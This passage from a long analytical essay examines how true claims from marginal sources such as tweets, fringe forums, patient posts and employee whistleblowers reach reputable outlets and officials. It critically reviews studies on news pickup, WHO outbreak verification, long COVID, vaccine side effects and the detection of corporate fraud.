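*Newswire versus Social Media for Disaster Response and Recovery* (2019) paired tweets about disasters with news articles on the same subject and reported that about 92% of the tweets came first. That figure excludes tweets with no matching article, so it can't show how many reached the press. An article may also repeat earlier reporting, so a tweet that came before it did not necessarily come before all press coverage. The paper also contradicts itself about which came first. It describes subtracting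 the article's date from the tweet's and getting mostly positive numbers, which would mean that the articles were usually earlier.

### Fringe forums

In *The Web Centipede* (2017), Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues studied how much small, extreme communities influence larger ones. They collected links posted between June 2016 and February 2017 on Twitter, in six Reddit communities and on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The links led to 45 mainstream and 54 "alternative" news sites.

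To estimate influence they used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each post temporarily makes further posts more likely:

expected posts of a link in a given minute = background rate + boosts from earlier posts on every platform

The background rate accounts for posts by people who found the link elsewhere, such as on Facebook or the news site itself. The model also gives each pair of platforms a weight, which is the number of extra posts on the second platform that one post on the first is expected to cause within 12 hours.

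Zannettou and colleagues estimated that each alternative news link posted on The_Donald, a Reddit community of Donald Trump's supporters, caused an average of about 0.08 posts of such links on Twitter. By that estimate, The_Donald's 7,797 posts caused about 620 of the 23,172 on Twitter, or 2.7%. The researchers attributed another 2% to 4chan's /pol/ board. For mainstream news, the two communities together accounted for about 6% of the links on Twitter. The researchers consider this a large influence for communities of their size.

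These percentages cover only links that appeared on Twitter, on /pol/ and in at least one of the Reddit communities. About 90% of links to mainstream sites and 82% of links to alternative sites appeared on only one of the three platforms. The model infers influence from timing, so it may attribute influence to a forum when an outside event led people to share a link on all the platforms at once.

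The more basic limitation is that every story in the study was already on a news site. Zannettou and colleagues measured how links to published stories spread among readers, not whether newspapers took up claims from 4chan. They did not read the stories or check their accuracy. Breitbart and the Russian state outlet RT accounted for nearly two-thirds of the links to alternative news sites on Twitter, and some of those links may have led to accurate reports. The data also leave out claims shared as screenshots, which are common on 4chan.

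### Fewer newsrooms to pick stories up

After one newspaper covers a story, others often do too, a pattern researchers call intermedia agenda setting. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) gives three possible reasons: outlets may depend on others for material, imitate prestigious ones, or follow whatever the rest are covering. All three predict that coverage in one outlet will follow coverage in another, so a correlation can't show which is correct. Earlier research that the paper reviews attributes copying partly to cost, because repeating a story is cheaper than reporting one. The paper also reviews a study of Belgian media in which language barriers reduced outlets' influence on one another.

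If cost is the main reason, a marginal claim depends on the few outlets that can still afford to investigate. The many other outlets copy the story cheaply, but only after one of those few publishes it.

The number of US newsrooms able to investigate stories has been falling for years. Fortune (2025) reports that the country had 7,325 newspapers in 2005 and 4,490 in 2025. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that nearly three a week closed over the following year, and that 238 counties now have no local source of news. The number of such counties rose by 26 in a year, the largest increase in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026).

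Surviving newsrooms have also shrunk or merged. The *Baltimore Sun* published 86,667 stories in 1991 and 23,668 in 2009. Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) describes how mergers have left fewer competing television newsrooms in Indianapolis, where a former producer remembers four viable ones around 2000.

Newspaper closures reduce the chance that anyone takes up a claim. In the earlier example, a true story had an 83% chance of appearing in at least one of five independent newspapers. With two newspapers the chance is 51%, and with one it is 30%. Two newsrooms that merge and share their stories may count as one.

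When local newspapers close, more local facts also go unreported by any reputable source. If no reporter attends a council meeting, the only account of it may be a resident's Facebook post. Excluding such posts then loses more information than it did when the paper was open, even if the resident is no more accurate than before. Nobody seems to have compared the capture rate in a town before and after its newspaper closed, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the 2009 Baltimore figures are probably too favourable for a place that has since lost its main newspaper.

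### False stories that cross over

False claims can reach reputable sources by the same routes as true ones. Reporters use tweets to cover breaking events, and may publish a hoax if they put speed before accuracy. *Which tweets 'deserve' to be included in news stories?* (2022) describes how round-the-clock news makes reporters choose between "being fast" and "being right".

A true claim can also become false while it spreads. The plan to put listening devices on Baltimore's buses existed when the niche website reported it. After the agency dropped the plan, 10 of the 14 local reports that Pew Research Center found, and another 12 from outside the city, still described it as under consideration. Most people who read about the plan therefore probably read outdated information.

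Encyclopedias can help a false claim move from marginal sources to reputable ones. Zannettou and colleagues mention research showing that editors catch most Wikipedia hoaxes quickly but that other websites cite some widely. If a newspaper repeats one of these hoaxes, Wikipedia's editors can then cite the newspaper as a reputable source for it.

Newspapers also print rumours to deny them. Many reputable newspapers covered the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, which falsely connected Democratic politicians and a Washington restaurant to child abuse, in order to debunk it. A phrase tracker would count those articles the same way as articles that endorsed the theory. Researchers would have to read what each article said about the claim to tell them apart.

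None of these studies measured how often the press reports false stories as true, and how much credibility a claim gains by migrating depends on that rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them true, a reported claim had a 77% chance of being true if the press took up 30% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones. If reporters rushing to cover a disaster took up 10% of the false ones, the chance would be only 25%, and it would not rise if ten more newspapers copied the first report.

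## Informal and official reports of outbreaks, illnesses and side effects

Newspapers rarely go back to find out whether the rumours they ignored were true. Health authorities have more reason to check, because a false report of cholera can damage a country's trade, and people can die if nobody follows up a true one. They are also better able to check, since doctors can examine patients and laboratories can test samples, whoever reported the outbreak first.

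### How WHO checks rumours

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, set up a team to do this in early 1997. Grein, Kamara and colleagues (2000), in *Rumors of disease in the global village*, describe its procedure:

1. The team collected reports from governments, charities, the press, email discussion groups such as ProMED, and a Canadian system that monitored some 600 news and medical sources.
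2. It picked out events that might matter internationally because they were unusually deadly, could cross borders, could disrupt travel or trade, or would probably require outside help.
3. It emailed WHO's regional offices, which asked the country's health authorities for confirmation. It could also ask organisations working in the area, such as the Red Cross.
4. It decided whether there were more cases than normal for that population and period, and whether the event was still important.
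5. It sent the details to about 800 health workers and officials in a confidential weekly list. WHO's public website carried only outbreaks that officials had confirmed.

Between July 1997 and July 1999 the team listed 246 outbreaks. Unofficial sources supplied the first report of 71% of them, and the team failed to substantiate only two of the 246. It also followed up 69 events that it did not list. Of these, 58 turned out not to be outbreaks or not to matter internationally, and 4 were unsubstantiated, including two reports of smallpox, which vaccination had already eradicated. The team never reached a conclusion about the other 7. In total, 6 of the 315 events it followed up, or 1.9%, were unsubstantiated. Counting the 7 unresolved events as unsubstantiated would raise the figure to 4.1%.

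The 98% figure covers only the 315 reports that the team had picked from a much larger number, so it doesn't show that 98% of disease rumours are true. Grein and colleagues don't give the total, but suppose it was 3,000. If 0.1% of the reports that the team set aside concerned important outbreaks that WHO never otherwise learned of, WHO missed about 3 important outbreaks and caught 99%. If the share was 5%, it missed about 134 and caught only 65%. Grein and colleagues thought that few important outbreaks were known only to local people, but acknowledged that the number was unknown.

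The check was also less independent than a laboratory test, because the team relied heavily on national health authorities, some of which may have had reasons to deny an outbreak. The team asked charities too, which reduced this problem but can't have removed it.

WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reports that WHO staff and systems scanned about 666,000 raw signals in the week of 15–21 June 2026. Of these, 36, or about 1 in 18,500, met the threshold for further assessment. WHO escalated 23 of those and verified four new events that week. Most of the other signals were presumably repetitive or irrelevant, but nobody has published a check of a random sample of them. WHO warns that if its table lists no signals, that does not imply an absence of activity.

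### How far officials lag behind

Outbreaks appeared on the weekly list a median of three days after the first report. Most of the delay came before that report. For outbreaks whose start date Grein and colleagues knew, WHO received its first report a median of 18 days after the outbreak began, and official sources were about as slow as unofficial ones.

Later researchers compared the dates on which informal and official sources published their reports. Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, summarise three earlier studies, by Chan, Mondor and Tsai and their respective colleagues, and add their own:

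| Study | Outbreaks from | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1996–2006 | First informal report, then WHO's public bulletin | 16 days |
| Mondor and colleagues | 1996–2009 | Outbreaks that others reported first, and outbreaks that governments reported first | 10 days |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2003–2009 | ProMED, then WHO, for bird flu and H1N1 influenza | 4.09 days |
| Bahk and colleagues | June–December 2012 | First informal report, then any online report by an official body | 1.26 days |

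Bahk and colleagues see a steadily shrinking lag across these four studies, which measured different things. The 10-day figure, from *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012), is the difference between two separate groups of outbreaks, not a lag. The 103 outbreaks that non-governmental sources reported first became public a median of 23 days after they began, compared with 33 days for the 163 that governments reported first. This difference could have been due to chance.

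Governments were first to report 61% of the outbreaks in Mondor and colleagues' study, whereas unofficial sources were first to report 71% of those on WHO's list, which Grein and colleagues studied. The two studies probably classified some of the same reports differently. If WHO's team learned of an outbreak from a newspaper that quoted a health ministry, Grein and colleagues would have counted the source as unofficial, but Mondor and colleagues looked for whoever had first made the information public.

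The definition of an official source also changed. Chan and colleagues used WHO's public bulletin, while Bahk and colleagues accepted a post on a health ministry's Facebook page. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) also used the bulletin. In its data, outbreaks became public a median of 32 days after they began and reached the bulletin after a median of 49, which suggests a gap of about 17 days, almost the same as the oldest figure in the table. The time to reach the bulletin fell by an average of only 2.1% a year. At that rate it would have fallen by about 29% between 1996 and 2012, whereas the lags in the table fell by 92%, so much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change of definition. An encyclopedia may have to wait more than two weeks for official word of an outbreak if it requires WHO's bulletin,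 rather than a day if it accepts a ministry's social media posts.

### What the extra time buys

Bahk and colleagues used HealthMap, a website that collects disease reports from around the world. They searched its informal feeds, mostly news services, for matches to 170 official reports of new outbreaks, and found 111. Informal sources were first to report about 78 of these outbreaks, which is 70% of the matches and 46% of the original 170. The other 59 official reports (34.7%) had no match in the informal feeds.

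Because the study started from official reports, it can measure how long they lagged behind informal ones but not what share of true informal reports ever became official. The same is true of the studies that started from WHO's bulletin.

Some informal reports that came out before official ones may also have relied on official information. On 24 July 2012 the BBC reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent 31 minutes before Britain's Health Protection Agency published the same number, but the BBC may well have got its information from the agency. Other informal reports had a longer lead. For example, a local news site in Uganda reported two cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, two days before WHO reported three.

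In 22% of the outbreaks, the first official report came a median of 6.78 days after the first informal one and contained more information, usually a higher number of cases or a laboratory result. In another 27%, the official source published the same information as the informal one between 1 and 51 days later, adding only official confirmation.

Informal sources did worse in a study that started from laboratory-confirmed cases. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge used those cases to date 238 seasonal influenza outbreaks in 24 countries, then looked for jumps in the number of reports on HealthMap and a similar WHO system. The jumps revealed 73.5% of the outbreaks, but only 9.2% within two weeks of the start. In half of the countries, HealthMap did not search for news in the official language. Counting reports is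 also better suited to familiar diseases than to new ones, which a single article can reveal if somebody reads it.

A shorter lag does not always help much either. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that faster testing of samples in California could have alerted the world to the 2009 influenza pandemic about a week earlier, on 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States.

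### Why officials became faster

Official reporting did speed up somewhat, even if the table exaggerates the change. One likely cause is the epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. China reported the epidemic to WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that it had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November 2002. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the disease spread to 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion.

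In 2005 WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks. The new version requires governments to tell WHO about events of possible concern within 24 hours, and it explicitly lets WHO act on information from other sources. A government that hides an outbreak now has to expect WHO to learn of it from newspapers and ask the government about it.

The treaty can't be the whole explanation, because it only took effect in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks after that date were discovered sooner than earlier ones, but the difference was larger when they split the period at June 2005 instead. They also found no clear change after June 2007 in how soon the public heard. Governments may have begun improving their systems after SARS, before the treaty took effect. Better internet access also made it easier for officials to publish reports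 and to read what others were saying. If a ministry confirms an outbreak because it saw a news story, the informal report has shortened the lag, but Mondor and colleagues could not test how often this happens.

Kluberg and colleagues found little further improvement between 2010 and 2014, and argued that more progress would require better local health services. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fits that view. By 22 June the country had 1,094 confirmed cases, and some districts that had only just begun reporting cases had patients who had fallen ill in early May. WHO attributed the gaps to insecurity and shortages of staff, transport and laboratory capacity; without testing, monitoring the news cannot confirm infections.

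### Long COVID

WHO had a routine for checking reports that a disease had appeared somewhere new, but it was less prepared for patients' reports that a disease lasted longer than doctors thought. In February 2020 a joint report by WHO and Chinese experts put the typical recovery time from mild COVID-19 at about two weeks. People who were still ill after that began to find one another online. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) traces what happened next. Callard and Perego both have the illness, and Perego named it. The last date below comes from *Long Covid* (Miyake and Martin, 2021).

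| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Patients describe lasting symptoms on social media |
| April | Newspapers start to publish patients' own accounts |
| 5 May | The BMJ publishes an account by Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases, of seven weeks of illness |
| 11 May | A team of patients publishes a survey that lists more than 50 symptoms |
| 20 May | Perego uses the hashtag #LongCovid for the first time |
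| 19 June | WHO's technical lead for COVID-19 acknowledges lingering effects in some mild cases |
| 9 July | An article reports that 87.4% of a group of hospital patients still had symptoms 60 days after falling ill |
| 21 August | WHO's director-general meets patients' representatives |
| 13 November | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) officially acknowledges the condition |

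The WHO meeting came 93 days after the hashtag, and the CDC's acknowledgement came 177 days after it. Newspapers and the BMJ had published the claim before the hashtag gave it a name, so the first posts in March are a better starting point. The claim reached a newspaper about one month after those posts, the BMJ after two months, an article with measurements after four, and the meeting at WHO after five. An encyclopedia that accepts newspapers could have mentioned lasting symptoms in April, but one that requires research articles for medical claims would have had to wait until July.

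In May 2020, WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, said there was "very little evidence" that people were persistently ill. That may have fairly described the published research. But according to Callard and Perego, no peer-reviewed article had yet documented lasting symptoms, and researchers were not studying patients outside hospital. The lack of evidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the patients were right. In July, however, Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, said there was "no question" that a considerable number of people had lasting symptoms, and mentioned online chat groups as evidence.

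Five months is quick for a new illness, and the patients had unusual advantages. Thousands of people fell ill at about the same time, and some were doctors, academics or politicians. Garner could write for the BMJ, and the British MP Andrew Gwynne raised the subject in Parliament while ill with long COVID. Callard and Perego argue that patients with professional authority found it easier to be heard. Patients with a rarer illness and no such authority could wait far longer, and we are less likely to know about them.

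Research was still needed to estimate how common lasting symptoms were. Miyake and Martin collected about 295,000 posts that mentioned them between January and August 2020, an average of 1,230 a day. More than half of the tweets in their collection for the whole year were retweets, so the counts reflect attention more than the number of people who were ill. Estimates of how common the condition was came from an app on which users recorded their symptoms. In June, its data suggested that one in ten people might still have symptoms after three weeks.

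### Menstrual changes after vaccination

Officials took longer to reach a conclusion about patients' reports of changed periods after COVID-19 vaccination. By April 2021, posts on social media had attracted enough press attention for researchers to start a survey. Lee, Junkins and colleagues published the results in *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* on 15 July 2022, about a year after they finished collecting answers. The review *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding* reports that 39,129 vaccinated people took part and that 42% of those with regular cycles bled more heavily than usual.

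That percentage can't show that vaccines were the cause, because people who had noticed a change were more likely to fill in the survey, and it had no unvaccinated group for comparison. Reports to regulators had the same weaknesses. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* mentions more than 11,000 reports of menstrual problems in the United States by April 2022 and more than 50,000 in Britain. Periods vary from month to month, so many of the millions of people vaccinated would have had an unusual one anyway.

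Researchers found better evidence in period-tracking apps, whose users had recorded their cycles before anyone knew what the records would show. *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* describes Edelman and colleagues' study of 19,622 people, 14,936 of them vaccinated. After the first dose, vaccinated people's cycles were 0.71 days longer than those of unvaccinated people, and after the second they were 0.56 days longer. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines* adds that cycle length returned to normal in the next cycle. *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19* (Boniface, Darney and colleagues, 2025) found a temporary change of less than a day after influenza vaccination too, so the effect may not be specific to COVID-19 vaccines.

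In June 2022 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found no link between the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and missed periods, but continued to examine heavy bleeding, according to *PRAC June 2022 update of COVID-19 vaccins and new safety information* (2022), a notice from the Belgian medicines agency (AFMPS). On 28 October the committee recommended listing heavy bleeding as a side effect of both vaccines, with unknown frequency, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 24–27 October* (2022). By then the Dutch side-effects centre Lareb alone had 9,379 reports of menstrual bleeding, according to its *Heavy menstrual bleeding in product information Pfizer and Moderna vaccines*.

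The EMA's decision on heavy bleeding came about 18 months after widespread press attention. The evidence that vaccination causes heavy bleeding is still weaker than the evidence that it lengthens cycles. The review of abnormal bleeding describes an app study of 9,555 people in which vaccinated and unvaccinated users had the same number of heavy days, and about 34.5% of the unvaccinated also reported bleeding more. Someone who believed the posts in April 2021 would have been right that periods could change, but could not have known that cycles would typically lengthen by less than a day and soon return to normal.

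### Searching social media for side effects

Long COVID and menstrual changes are well known because patients' reports were at least partly right. To find out how often posts reveal side effects, researchers need to start with a list of drugs and look at everything people wrote about them. WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from September 2014 to December 2017, did this on a large scale.

*Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than six million Facebook and Twitter posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. Software identified the drug and the symptom in each post, then tested whether the two appeared together more often than expected. If 5% of posts about one drug mention headaches, compared with 1% of posts about other drugs, the ratio is 5 and the software may raise an alert.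 The researchers compared the alerts with two lists of known side effects and ran the same tests on VigiBase, WHO's database of suspected side effects collected by national drug-safety centres.

Each method's score was the area under a curve that plots correct alerts against false ones. This is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false one, so ranking at random would score 0.5.

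| | Facebook and Twitter | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 200 side effects from the project's own list | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Score on 62 side effects that US regulators added to drug labels | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Caught early, project's list | 31 (16%) at best | 66 (33%) |
| Caught early, US list | 4 (6%) at best | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than chance. The 31 early alerts are less impressive than they look, because a method that scores about 0.5 tends to flag false side effects about as often as real ones. An alert from the software would therefore not have helped a regulator judge whether a side effect was real.

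The failure was partly due to the software. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, criticises WEB-RADR for finding symptoms mainly by matching strings of text, a method it calls extremely basic even for the time. Patients misspell drug names and describe symptoms in slang, which string matching can miss. Current language models would interpret such posts much more accurately, so the result is weak evidence about what a search could find today. IMI, the European research partnership behind WEB-RADR, reported a few niches where posts might help, such as skin discomfort and elevated mood.

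A smaller study with better tools, *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals* (Pierce, Bouri and colleagues, 2017), examined ten safety problems that the FDA had recently identified. It gathered 935,246 posts about the products involved. Software picked out 98,252 that seemed to describe a side effect, and further screening for the ten problems left 13 for doctors to assess. Posts about two of the ten problems contained enough detail to justify an investigation, and only one of those two had appeared on social media before the FDA noticed it.

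Both studies started from side effects that official systems had already recognised, so they left out any that regulators have still missed, and there may be many. Pierce and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 96% of harmful drug reactions never reach regulators. Some patients will have mentioned theirs only online.

A single post about a drug is also much harder to check than a report of an outbreak. WHO's team could ask a named country about a named disease, and a laboratory test could often confirm or rule it out. A patient who develops a rash after taking a pill might have developed it anyway, so somebody has to compare large groups of people to find out whether the pill was the cause. The EMA was responsible for investigating side effects and still took about 18 months to decide on heavy bleeding, while WHO usually verified important outbreaks within two days. True reports therefore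 migrate fast when an institution is responsible for checking them and has a quick way to do so. If no regulator is investigating a side effect, the lack of official confirmation is very weak evidence that the patients are wrong.

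## Statistics on who exposes corporate fraud, and how much stays hidden

Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, expose a small part of corporate fraud in the United States. Public companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts every year, and the SEC can investigate and fine companies, but having somebody responsible for checking is not enough to expose most fraud.

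Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million, among others. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who had started the chain of events. In the Enron case, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which acted before Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the company's whistleblower. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so the frauds are technically allegations.

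Managers and directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Frauds | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
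| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.6% |

In a 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of frauds, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%. The final article, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, concludes, as both earlier versions did, that detection depends on many kinds of people, including several not appointed to detect fraud. In the final article's data, employees exposed as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined.

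Auditors, regulators and established news media, which most rules for choosing sources would treat as reputable, exposed 66 of the 152 frauds. Employees, short sellers, customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms exposed 65, and analysts exposed the other 21. So true information about fraud started with marginal sources about as often as with reputable ones. The marginal share could be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the reporters. It could also be lower, because Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers with 17 of their 22 cases based on unusually heavy short selling beforehand, and those investors may have traded on a suspicion without telling anybody.

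The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* broke 10 of the 20 media cases. Small trade publications broke four others. One of them, *Cancer Letter*, was the first to report fraud at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. An editor who accepted only national newspapers as sources would have had to wait for one of them to cover those four cases.

### What moves people to speak

Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, while a short seller has to search published accounts for signs of one. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information raises by 15 percentage points the chance that a given kind of person exposes a fraud.

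But of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. More than a third of the employees who exposed fraud stayed anonymous. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got only a small consulting contract in return. He said he could not find another job and had to leave his home town.

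Employees expose fraud more often in healthcare, where they are more likely to be eligible for a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Three such cases in the sample had paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. These rewards are more often available in healthcare because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of frivolous lawsuits was also lower in healthcare, so the rewards don't appear to have attracted more baseless accusations.

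Auditors have good access to information about fraud but little incentive to expose it. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by somebody else. Journalists did better. Of those who broke a fraud story, 18% (only three people) had a better job a year later, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar posts.

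Reporters gain most from exposing fraud at well-known companies. The median total of fines and settlements was $145.5 million in the cases that the media exposed, compared with $34 million in all 152 cases. The absence of press reports is therefore better evidence against a huge fraud at a well-known company than against a modest one at a little-known company.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors and protected employees who report fraud. Afterward, auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%, but employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Protecting an employee's current job may not help much if colleagues shun them or the company goes bankrupt.

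All these figures describe frauds that somebody exposed, so none of them shows how many stayed hidden.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the hidden share of fraud by studying companies that Arthur Andersen had audited. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large public companies in the United States. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems before anyone could blame them. Reporters and short sellers also searched these companies for the next Enron. The companies drew this extra scrutiny because of their auditor, not because anyone had evidence against them.

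Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They give totals and ratios, from which these counts follow:

| Misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
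| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The ratio leads to a detection rate as follows:

detection rate at other companies = *R* × *s* × *k*

Here *R* is the ratio in the last column, *s* is the share of the former clients' frauds that came to light, and *k* is how common fraud was among the former clients relative to other companies. Dyck and colleagues assume that the scrutiny exposed all of the former clients' frauds (*s* = 1) and that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies (*k* = 1). The detection rate then equals *R*.

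They considered the first assumption most believable for misconduct that a new auditor would find, so they combined the first two rows of the table. This gave a detection rate of 0.33 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.39% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies (interval 7% to 14%) were committing securities fraud in a given year.

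The scrutiny almost certainly did not expose every fraud. If it exposed 80% of the former clients' frauds, the estimated normal detection rate falls from 33% to about 27%, and the estimated share of companies committing securities fraud rises to nearly 13%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call one-third an upper bound on detection.

An error in the second assumption could instead make the estimate of hidden fraud too high. If fraud had been 1.5 times as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies, the detection rate would be 50% and the share of fraudulent companies about 7%. To check the assumption, Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Some of the measures count only misconduct that somebody caught, so a lax auditor could have concealed a difference,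 but others rely on warning signs in the accounts themselves, such as profits well above cash flow.

Several further checks support the result, with some weak spots:

- **Location.** Earlier research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, but leaving out Texas moved the ratio for restatements only from 0.34 to 0.32.
- **Industry.** Leaving out one industry at a time kept the ratio for restatements between 0.31 and 0.37. The ratio for auditor-detected fraud is more fragile, since it rests on 21 cases. Without communications and transport companies it doubled to 0.59, and chance could then explain the difference between the groups.
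- **Smaller companies.** Among companies with less than $750 million in assets, the ratio was 0.42 for restatements and 0.29 for securities fraud.
- **Later years.** If Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest, people should have gone on exposing more misconduct at them after the attention faded. In 2004–2006 the ratio was 1.12 for restatements and 0.98 for SEC enforcement. It was 0.63 for securities fraud, so exposures were still about 1.6 times as common among former clients, although that gap could be due to chance.

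The 10% figure is less secure than the one-third figure. Restatements supplied 168 of the 189 cases behind the combined rate, and a company can restate its accounts without having committed fraud. Applying that rate to securities fraud assumes that securities fraud and misstated accounts are equally hard to detect. The ratio for securities fraud alone, 0.47, would put the share of companies committing it at about 7%. The published interval doesn't allow for this choice of rate, or for a new auditor who insists on restating accounts that another reasonable auditor would have left alone. The detection rate also covers only 25 months, so some frauds counted as hidden may have come out later.

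Dyck and colleagues report that other methods mostly give higher figures. A survey of 169 chief financial officers found that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model of company accounts also gave 18%. A study of newly listed companies put the share committing fraud at 10% to 15%. These studies define misconduct differently, but none suggests that most fraud is exposed.

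### Why the Andersen estimate is unusual

Grimes used three leaked secrets to estimate how readily secrets leak, so he could not account for those that hadn't leaked. Dyck and colleagues could account for undetected frauds because exposure suddenly became much more likely for a large group of companies, for a reason unrelated to their conduct. The additional frauds exposed are a sample of those that would normally have gone uncounted.

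Researchers can rarely use this design. The scrutiny has to be unexpected, since executives who expect a new auditor may stop the fraud or hide it better, and a similar group of companies has to be mostly spared from it for comparison. The Enron scandal made people more suspicious of all companies. That probably raised detection at the other 2,404 too, which would make the hidden share look smaller than it normally is. Andersen's collapse also happened only once, in one country, before the reforms of 2002 had taken full effect. Dyck speculates in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that the proportion is similar in Canada.

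One-third of frauds became public, but that figure is not a capture rate. An employee may have accurately described some of the hidden frauds on a message board, while only the people involved knew about others. Using marginal sources could uncover only the frauds that somebody had described, and the Andersen data don't measure how many there were.

By this estimate, the absence of a fraud report is weak evidence that a large company is not committing fraud. If false reports are negligible, it should lower the chance of fraud only from 10% to about 7%.

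### Tips to the regulator

The SEC's whistleblower programme gives some idea of how much of what people report about fraud is useless to investigators. The programme pays people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, or roughly one award for every 560 tips.

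Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. Without theirs, there was about one award for every 310 tips. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, puts the number of tips from everyone else at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, so that number rose by more than a third in 2025. The number of awards hardly changed. Phillips & Cohen, a firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that 47 people received awards in 2024, though they shared over $255 million.

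The award rate is a poor measure of how many tips are true. Awards often come years after the tip, and a tip can be accurate but concern a small violation or one that investigators already know about. One whistleblower in 2025 saved the SEC's staff a lot of time but received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money. The SEC also denied awards to 275 people. Its grounds for denial include that the information never reached its enforcement staff or that they didn't use it. Investigators can also be wrong to ignore a tip, as they were with six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff.

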